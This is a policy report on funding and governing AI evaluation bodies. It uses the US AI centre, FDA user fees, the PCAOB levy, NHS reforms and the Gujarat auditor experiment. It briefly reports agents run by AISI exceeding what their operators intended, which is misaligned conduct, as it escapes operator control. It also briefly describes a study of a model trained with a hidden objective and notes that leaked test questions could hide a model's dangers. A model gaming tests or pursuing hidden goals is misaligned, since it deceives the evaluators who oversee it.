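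In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a more lasting basis in law, though that basis would end five years after enactment. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. If the bill became law in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money. The bill would also exempt at most 15 technical experts from the normal rules for hiring and pay.

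The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million was too little. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed removing the limit on experts, and withdrew that too. The committee's chairman said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

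Congress has not settled the matter since. On 23 July, Obernolte and others introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require independent audits and other safety measures, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Compulsory audits would increase demand for testers, making it more urgent to decide who pays them.

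The annual spending bills are also unfinished. The House plan in May would have given NIST about $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own bills for fiscal 2027 on 12 November. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that funding levels are still unsettled and that a stopgap law is due to expire on 11 December. Stopgap laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level, so the centre probably still has $10 million or less.

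Tax funding also gives influence to whoever is in office. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISSI as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, adds that a White House office had become an informal boss to some of its officials. A levy might not have prevented this, because a centre inside a government department takes instructions from ministers or their equivalents however it is funded.

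Taxes are the fairest source of money for small developers, and the easiest to start with, since governments already collect them. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, favoured more federal support for independent AI auditing. It suggested paying for training, research, data and computing power, and also wanted the government to be able to run evaluations itself. The main objection is that the public would pay some of a rich company's costs.

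### User fees and the American drug regulator

The best-known system for making companies pay is run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's review of their clinical trials. In fiscal 2026 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Companies pay separately for the trials themselves, which usually cost far more. A fee for AI testing would pay for both the tests and the official review of the results.

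The fees came with deadlines, which the FDA had negotiated with the industry. In the first five years, the fees paid for about 600 extra staff. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In 2003, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied approval times and concluded that the number of staff mattered more than who paid them. If so, hiring the extra staff with tax money could have achieved much of the same improvement.

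Researchers disagree about what happened to safety. The GAO found that 3.5 percent of new drugs approved between 1993 and 2000 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1 percent for 1985 to 1992, but there were too few withdrawals to support a firm conclusion. In 2008 Carpenter and two co-authors compared drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems after approval, which is consistent with reviewers having rushed. FDA staff disputed the data.

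The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, also writing in 2008, estimated that faster access to drugs under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their upper limit for the harm from drugs later withdrawn was about 56,000 years. Both findings could be correct, because a policy can save lives overall and still cause avoidable mistakes near a deadline. For an AI testing service, accepting developers' money may therefore be less dangerous than promising a verdict by a fixed date.

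The FDA waives the application fee for a company's first drug if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees in total. This helps a new company before it has a product to sell. A similar rule for AI would also exempt a rich laboratory with few staff, a flaw it would share with the European Union's definition of a small firm. A start-up would also have to pay from its second model onwards, and AI developers release models much more often than small drug companies release new drugs.

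Fees have given the industry some influence over the FDA's priorities. The law must be renewed every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates the next set of fees and deadlines with drug companies. The current version expires in September 2027. Until 2002 the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so the money sped up approvals but did not pay for later checks that might catch a mistake. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, notes that the fees generally serve narrow goals such as reducing delays. It still recommends a similar programme for AI, and argues that an AI regulator would need far less than the FDA's $7.2 billion budget, since the FDA is responsible for the safety of about 30,000 medical products.

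A more recent proposal is meant to keep the fees but remove companies' influence over their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for outside checks because they profit from products that create risks. Companies would not choose their evaluator and could not suppress its findings. The fee would depend on the expected workload, including the number of major changes to a model, and would be lower for smaller firms. This is fairer than charging everyone the same, but a company that pays more for each major change has a reason to describe its changes as minor.

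AI assessors currently rely on a mixture of donations and payments from frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. They compare the pressure to please a paying client with that in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A public body with no competitors would face less of this pressure, but if three laboratories supplied most of its fee income, it could hardly afford to lose one.

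### A levy and the American audit board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Its money comes mainly from a yearly charge on the listed companies. The board first draws up a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve, and then divides the charge in proportion to market value:

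company's charge = total charge × company's market value ÷ market value of all companies that pay

Suppose the board needs $350 million from companies worth $50 trillion in total. A company worth $50 billion pays $350,000, and one worth $100 million pays $700. Ordinary companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing. Separate rules apply to investment funds and to brokers and dealers. The board can make companies pay because an auditor may not give a clean audit opinion to a company whose charge is overdue.

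Because the board sets the total first, a fall in the stock market does not reduce its income. A fixed-rate levy would be less stable, since a fall in the industry's revenue would cut the testing budget. Companies also owe the same amount whether or not the board inspects their auditor that year, so no company can save money by avoiding scrutiny.

The levy does not protect the board from politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate removed that part. The levy is also only a partial precedent. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the levy makes only the inspector of auditors financially independent. An AI levy that paid for the tests themselves would go further.

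Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing, but they acknowledge little evidence on how well such alternatives work. Stein and colleagues recommend combining public money with industry fees. With both sources, the service could keep running if a legislature cut one of them.

### Philanthropy

Donors can act faster than a legislature and can pay for work that no government has asked for. They are useful for funding a pilot or developing a new test that everyone can use, but they are a poor basis for a universal service because they can change their minds and nobody has a right to their money. Britain's voluntary hospitals relied on donations for much of their history, but by the 1930s many depended heavily on payments from patients and savings schemes. The supply of hospital care also varied with local wealth.

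A further difficulty with AI is that some of the donors also have money in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Such a donor may be entirely sincere, but a public body would find it awkward to depend on his money while testing Anthropic's models. Gifts from the companies themselves create the same conflict of interest more directly.

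### What a levy would cost each developer

A service costing $100 million a year would be a little larger than the high-case service with 100 developers. On the 2024 revenue figure behind the earlier staffing estimate, a levy would need a rate of:

$100 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.4 percent

The industry is much larger in 2026, but its revenue is hard to add up. Google and Meta earn part of their AI income from advertising and other products, and when a cloud company resells a model, the same sale can appear in two firms' accounts. At $100 billion of revenue, the illustrative figure used earlier, the rate falls to 0.1 percent. It would be 0.2 percent at $50 billion and 0.05 percent at $200 billion. A developer that passed on a 0.1 percent levy in full would add two cents to a $20 subscription.

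How the levy is divided matters much more to a small developer than the overall rate. The next table uses an invented industry of 500 developers (10 large, 90 medium-sized and 400 small) with total revenue of $100 billion. In the last row, no developer pays on its first $10 million of revenue, so the rate has to rise slightly, to 0.1015 percent.

| | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
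|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $9.5 billion | $50 million | $1.25 million |
| Flat fee | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Revenue levy | $9.5 million | $50,000 | $1,250 |
| Revenue levy with exemption | $9.63 million | $40,600 | $0 |

The flat fee takes 16 percent of the small developer's revenue and 0.002 percent of the large one's. It would drive some small developers out of business, although the service is intended to help them. Every developer could afford the plain revenue levy, but collecting $1,250 from each of 400 small developers would raise only $500,000, and the paperwork could use up much of that. Exempting the first $10 million looks well worth the cost to each large developer, which is about $135,000 more a year, or 1.4 percent of its bill.

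Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability to pay. Z.ai, whose stock market value is hundreds of times its revenue, would owe only about $96,000 under the levy with the exemption. A laboratory that had raised billions but sold nothing would owe nothing. The audit board's method, based on market value, would charge both more, but many AI companies are private, so they have no daily share price. A government could instead set a minimum charge for any developer that spends more than a certain amount on training models.

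A larger problem is that one country cannot tax the whole industry's revenue. Suppose Britain imposed the levy alone and British customers supplied $4 billion of the $100 billion. The rate for a $100 million service would then be 2.5 percent, and developers elsewhere would benefit from the tests without contributing. Several countries could share the cost, as the Canadian provinces and the federal government do, but that would take years to negotiate. A levy would also miss most foreign developers of open-weight models, since people can use those models without paying the developer. Taxes would therefore have to pay for testing such models, and for the first years of the service.

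## Keeping the evaluators independent of laboratories and ministers

Whoever pays for a testing body can influence it, and so can whoever appoints its head, gives it instructions or decides what it may publish. A company wants a good result before a launch, and a minister seeking that company's investment may want one too. British governments have reorganised the NHS repeatedly, partly to settle how much control ministers should have over it.

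### How ministers have run the NHS

Before 1948 nobody was responsible for British hospitals as a whole. Voluntary hospitals answered to their governors and donors, and municipal hospitals to local councils. The 1946 Act put the Minister of Health in charge, so that one person had to answer to Parliament for the entire service. The Minister appointed the members of regional boards, which ran most hospitals on the Minister's behalf.

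Ministers often heard little about what happened on the wards, because the boards that ran the hospitals were also their main source of information. In 1967 a nursing assistant's account of cruelty to patients at Ely Hospital in Cardiff reached a newspaper. An inquiry led by the barrister Geoffrey Howe confirmed much of it and criticised the managers who should have noticed. Richard Crossman, the minister responsible, published the full report in 1969 and set up a separate team to visit hospitals and report to him. A minister in charge of AI testing would need a similar team to check on the evaluators, because evaluators are poor judges of their own mistakes.

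In the 1980s a health authority both ran hospitals and decided what care its population needed, and a hospital that treated more patients had higher costs but no extra income. The next big change came in April 1991, when the government separated purchasers from providers. Health authorities and some family doctors bought care, and hospitals became self-governing trusts that competed for their contracts.

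Purchasers could compare prices and waiting times much more easily than the quality of treatment. The economists Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waits but higher death rates after heart attacks. Later governments kept the separation but fixed the price of each treatment. In 2013 Propper and two other co-authors found that, under fixed prices, death rates fell faster where hospitals had more competitors, although other researchers doubt that competition was the cause. A public fund that buys AI tests would also find quality hard to judge, so it should fix the fee to prevent evaluators from winning work with cheaper, shallower tests.

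In 2013 the coalition government tried to keep ministers out of daily management by giving much of the running of the English health service to NHS England, an arm's-length public body with its own board. Ministers set its objectives in a published mandate. Newswav's *Wes Streeting’s health bill brings back ‘democratic control’ of the NHS* says this kept some decisions out of everyday politics but made it hard to know whom to hold responsible for failures. Voters still blamed ministers, so ministers kept intervening. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, held regular Monday meetings with the service's leaders.

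In March 2025 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would abolish NHS England to restore democratic control and remove duplicated work. The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* calls the plan the largest NHS reorganisation in more than a decade. NHS England's functions would pass to the health secretary or to other bodies, such as the boards that plan local care. The bill reached its final Commons stages on 7 and 8 September 2026, according to The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). On 17 November the web page for UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) still listed a House of Lords version as the current text, so NHS England still exists in law. The UK government says the health department's restructuring and job cuts will follow only after the bill becomes law.

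Healthcare Management's *Government publishes Health Bill* quotes Hugh Alderwick of the Health Foundation, a research charity, who thinks the bill gives ministers too much power over the day-to-day running of the service. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026) records that the health minister Karin Smyth, replying to the committee debate, cited "substantial agreement" on the principle of abolition.

According to Healthcare Management, the government's May 2026 bill would also abolish the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in patient safety. Ministers could abolish NHS England and take back management of the service while leaving its safety investigators in place. They could likewise take over the management of an AI testing body without abolishing whoever checks its work.

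A sensible division would let ministers set the testing budget and broad priorities but give them no say over individual findings. Spending on AI testing, like spending on hospitals, is a political choice, and voters should be able to remove ministers over it. But whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems is a question of fact, and being elected gives a minister no special insight into it.

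### Three forms of testing body

In a **state laboratory**, public employees would test the models, much as AISI does. The best argument for this is that the staff can use secret knowledge about weapons and attackers, and have no client to please. A permanent laboratory can also keep its experts between tests, whereas a private evaluator may have to dismiss them when a contract ends.

The department that runs the laboratory may also want the industry to succeed, which would threaten the laboratory's independence. AISI belongs to the department that promotes British technology, and the American centre belongs to the Department of Commerce. Until 2000, Britain's Ministry of Agriculture similarly looked after both farmers' interests and food safety. It lost public trust when scientists linked BSE, a cattle disease, to a fatal brain disease in people. Parliament then created the Food Standards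 Agency, which is not headed by a minister and has a legal right to publish its advice. An AI testing laboratory could have the same two protections.

A public fund would choose and pay an independent evaluator for each model, drawn from private firms, universities and non-profits. This would break the financial link between the developer and the tester without requiring the government to hire every specialist. Because different evaluators would use different methods, one team's blind spot would not affect every model.

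Evaluators could still become too eager to please the fund. If alarming results brought larger budgets, they would have a reason to exaggerate risks, while a government that wanted reassurance could press them to understate risks. The fund would need to pay evaluators the same whatever they found. Its board would also attract lobbying, since it would decide which evaluators stayed in business.

**Accredited private auditors under a public overseer.** Developers would pay for their own audits, and a public body would decide who could carry them out and check the quality of their work. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose. They doubt that a government alone would have enough skill, staff and speed. Also, if a hostile administration closes a government laboratory, or the laboratory makes a bad mistake, no one else may be able to do the work.

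Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A separate accreditation programme would have several tiers and special endorsements, so that a firm might qualify to examine computer security but not biology. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on related cases.

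Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research. This gives them an interest in how the market develops, but it does not make the argument wrong.

An overseer can also fail through its own staff. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle American charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the oversight board planned to inspect. Former board employees had helped it obtain the lists. A waiting period between jobs would make such leaks less likely. An AI overseer would have even more to protect, because leaked test questions could make a dangerous model look safe.

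### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about auditors whose clients pay them comes from Indian factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the regulator.

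The old system already had strict rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

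The sample consisted of all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
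3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the surprise checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, falling just below it. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

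| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms.

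The reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of 0.21 would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. But the average reading was 191, so even a large cut could leave a plant well over the limit, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

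The dirtiest plants appear to have cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The average effect depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the high readings were real, but the estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports.

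The experiment also cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think some parts would not work alone. For example, a central pool does little good if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

### What would carry over to AI

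Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy, because a public evaluation service that is free at the point of use already pays the evaluators itself. It would only have to set a fee high enough for proper work. Accreditation would not be enough to keep evaluators honest. Gujarat certified its auditors, limited how long they could work for the same client and could withdraw their certificates, but they still filed false reports very often. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore have to repeat some of their tests as well as inspect their qualifications.

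Random assignment needs a large enough pool. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Suppose only six organisations can do expert tests of AI models, and only three of them have biologists. If one of the three recently advised the developer and another is busy, the service has only one left to assign. It could borrow specialists from another country's institute or pay new evaluators to learn alongside experienced ones. Until the pool grows, choosing an evaluator openly and giving reasons would be more honest than calling the choice random.

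Repeating an AI safety test is harder still. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, but two honest AI teams can get different scores from the same model because one writes better instructions or gives the model more attempts. A low score that a second team cannot reproduce might mean the first team was dishonest, careless or merely less skilled. The service could ask evaluators to record every attempt, so that a second team could rerun the same procedure before trying its own.

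The service could also plant a fault and see whether evaluators report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the employer secretly changes something the inspector ought to notice. Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had only black-box access and no training data, failed. Planted faults would show whether evaluators can find a problem, but an evaluator who recognised the exercise might work harder than usual.

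Back-checking 20 percent of expert AI tests would probably not be enough, because each evaluator does so few. An evaluator who did two a year would have a 64 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8) of going unchecked that year. To have a 90 percent chance of checking each such evaluator at least once a year, the service would have to repeat nearly seven tests in ten. That would cost much more, so the service might repeat one in five in full and review the recordings of the rest.

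The last difference is that Gujarat's regulator could punish plants. About one in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment, so an honest report could be very expensive for a plant. AISI has no such legal powers, so honest testing might change developers' behaviour less, although customers and insurers could apply some pressure if the results were public. Honest auditing also did not solve the problem of plants refusing to take part. Roughly three in ten filed no audit report in the first year, a similar rate under both systems.

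### The White House and the American centre

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the American centre, CAISSI, from the Commerce Department to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

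The Associated Press account of informal reporting to a White House office, which ABC News carried on 8 November, came from two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. It matches The Information's account in general direction, but both rely on unnamed sources and neither includes a written order.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for the resignation. The head of the centre's parent agency is now also the centre's acting director.

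Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that they have, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders have lost the easiest way to find out. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence against the view that companies want weak evaluators and governments want strong ones.

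The administration has given a partial explanation. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Others argue that a closer relationship could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but said in a statement that the President had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

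Coordination is a reasonable aim, since a warning is useless unless someone with authority reads it, but it does not require evaluators to take instructions about their findings. They could brief the White House and publish the same conclusions a few weeks later, with any dangerous details removed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. The same standard should apply to a government's assurance that a model is safe.

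National auditors show how the law can protect a public body from the government it examines. The head of Britain's National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament. A parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget. These protections could be difficult to copy inside an American department, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the sole head of a powerful consumer-protection agency from dismissal by the president. The Government Accountability Office avoids this problem because it is part of Congress.

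### Company resources in a British laboratory

British ministers have the different problem of accepting help from companies whose models a public body may examine. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the official announcement of 24 October, describes a new laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

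The laboratory's purpose is to detect biological threats early and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Its stated first tasks do not include testing the two companies' models for safety, so the companies are not paying their own examiners. But its staff would be well placed to advise ministers on whether those models made biological attacks easier. If they later did so, the conflict of interest would become direct, because they would depend on the same companies for their everyday tools.

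Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies are not giving cash. Credits can be worse for independence than cash, which a laboratory can spend with any supplier, because they tie its software and staff to one company's models, and replacing those models later would be expensive. The headline value of credits is also hard to check, because they may cost the company much less to supply than a customer would pay for them.

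The government is relying mainly on the laboratory's legal form to address worries about influence. The laboratory will be an independent non-profit with "sufficient autonomy" and a scientific advisory committee, and the government expects it to receive both philanthropic and public funding. The announcement includes no rules for cases where a company withdraws its support or dislikes a finding. It also names no director, site or start date, so there is still time to write those rules.

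The same question is likely to arise more directly in AI safety research. Stan reports that Nvidia, which sells chips to the leading developers, had promised $250 million of computing power to British work in that field earlier in October. A testing service should distinguish gifts of general computing power for its other work, which it would miss if an offended donor withdrew them, from free access to a developer's model for testing. Evaluators need that access to test the model, just as inspectors need to enter a factory to inspect it.

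### Safeguards and signs of failure

These cases suggest combining the three forms. A public fund would assign and pay most evaluators, a state laboratory would run the tests that need secret information, and a separate overseer would check both. The overseer should report to the legislature, because a minister who controlled both the tests and the checks could hide a failure in either.

The safeguards below would make interference harder, and each has a warning sign that outsiders or the overseer could look for. Most of these signs can also have innocent causes, so they are reasons to investigate rather than proof of interference.

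| Safeguard | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| The service chooses the evaluator, at random where the pool allows | A developer keeps getting the same evaluator, or withdraws models after learning who will test them |
| A common fund pays a fixed fee that covers proper work | Evaluators use far less computing time than the test should need |
| A second team repeats some tests and plants known faults | First results are regularly milder than the repeats, or scores bunch just below a danger threshold |
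| The law sets a deadline for publishing results, with reasons for anything removed | Bad results take longer to appear than good ones, or reports stop altogether |
| The head serves a fixed term, and only the legislature can approve a dismissal | Acting heads stay for months, or directors leave soon after unwelcome findings |
| Ministers give instructions in writing, and the service publishes them | Staff describe orders that are missing from the public record |
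| No company supplies more than a small share of the service's resources | Work stops when one company's credits run out, or donors' models get gentler tests |
| Staff disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a developer | A model does much better on old secret questions than on new ones, which suggests a leak |
| Developers may correct factual errors, and the service keeps every draft | Conclusions soften between drafts without any new evidence |

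## Obtaining the models and getting faults repaired

A free test prevents harm only if the developer hands over its model and then fixes the faults testers find. The NHS could rely on sick people to turn up, but a testing body cannot rely on developers to do so. AISI learned in autumn 2026 that even willing developers may not be free to take part.

### How AISI lost access for 17 days

A British minister said in May 2026 that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. That was an improvement on 2024, when Wired-Gov recorded MPs' worries that the institute could not access some developers' models.

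On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and reports that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once that month. A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government did this with every new frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials also wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models.

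Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes an order that led Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Mythos 5.1. How much choice it formally had may not have mattered much to Anthropic, since the same government had used export controls to take two of its models off the market in June.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Butcher attributes this to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. American developers can now share models early without annoying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

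*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real gap may have been longer. The interruption mattered because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the three September models were already on sale when access returned. Free tests could not have prevented this, since nobody had complained about the price.

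### What MPs want to change

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons, 18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Two of them are that AISI has no statutory power to obtain models and that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.

The committee praises AISI but notes that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, or that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. A power of access would solve only the first problem, so the committee separately lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

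The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, so British law could have trouble reaching them. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but some companies might then release their models in Britain late or not at all. The condition would also have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its model away.

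Small developers had little part in the start of Parliament's inquiry into AI security risks. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard at its first session from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and government officials. A law written with four very large companies in mind might not suit a firm with ten employees.

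The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027. Narayan (2026) had told the committee's chair in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". An earlier government went further and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The aim was still to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration" with developers, so a legal basis for the institute need not include a right to demand models.

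Two letters published on 30 November give some idea of the government's current thinking. AISI's directors wrote one to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he wrote the other to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of MPs who chair other committees (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham's principles include independent verification, and he wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027. The newspaper's account mentions no new legal power for AISI.

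### Voluntary agreements and legal powers

The American centre also depends on developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first of those in 2024, so five developers have now signed. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

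An agreement does not guarantee that a company's next model will be tested. xAI signed one in May, but the AI Safety Index published in July, which used evidence up to 3 June, found no named outside tester for xAI's model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the AI Act does not require a model to undergo an official test before release.

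| | AISI | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with five developers | The AI Act |
| Penalty for refusing access | None | None under the agreements | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to require repairs | None | None | Yes, for general-purpose models |

Developers may give testers more when they volunteer than when the law compels them. NIST reports that companies frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A company threatened with a fine may hand over only what the law specifies and answer questions slowly. However, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

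European regulators' powers also do not cover many of the developers that a universal service would. A start-up that lightly adapts someone else's model usually does not count as the provider of a general-purpose model. Testing could reasonably be compulsory for models above a published danger threshold, whatever the size of the company, and voluntary but open to everyone else.

### Why a small developer might refuse a free test

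A start-up may have few assets besides its model. If the testers copy the weights to their own computers, a leak could destroy the company, and a leaked version without safeguards could be dangerous. Government testers make mistakes. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that over the summer AI agents run by AISI and other organisations had gone beyond what their operators intended. Black-box tests reveal less, but they carry less risk of theft because the model can stay on the developer's servers.

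Testing could also increase a company's exposure to liability. Suppose a test shows that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, the company launches it anyway, and a user dies. The family's lawyers could use the test report to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that had never tested could plead ignorance, which creates a perverse incentive not to test. However, a court might still find that a careful company would have tested.

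The problem is worse for firms that build on other companies' models. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify risks. Testing could give a start-up in that position written proof of a fault that it did not create and cannot fix at the source.

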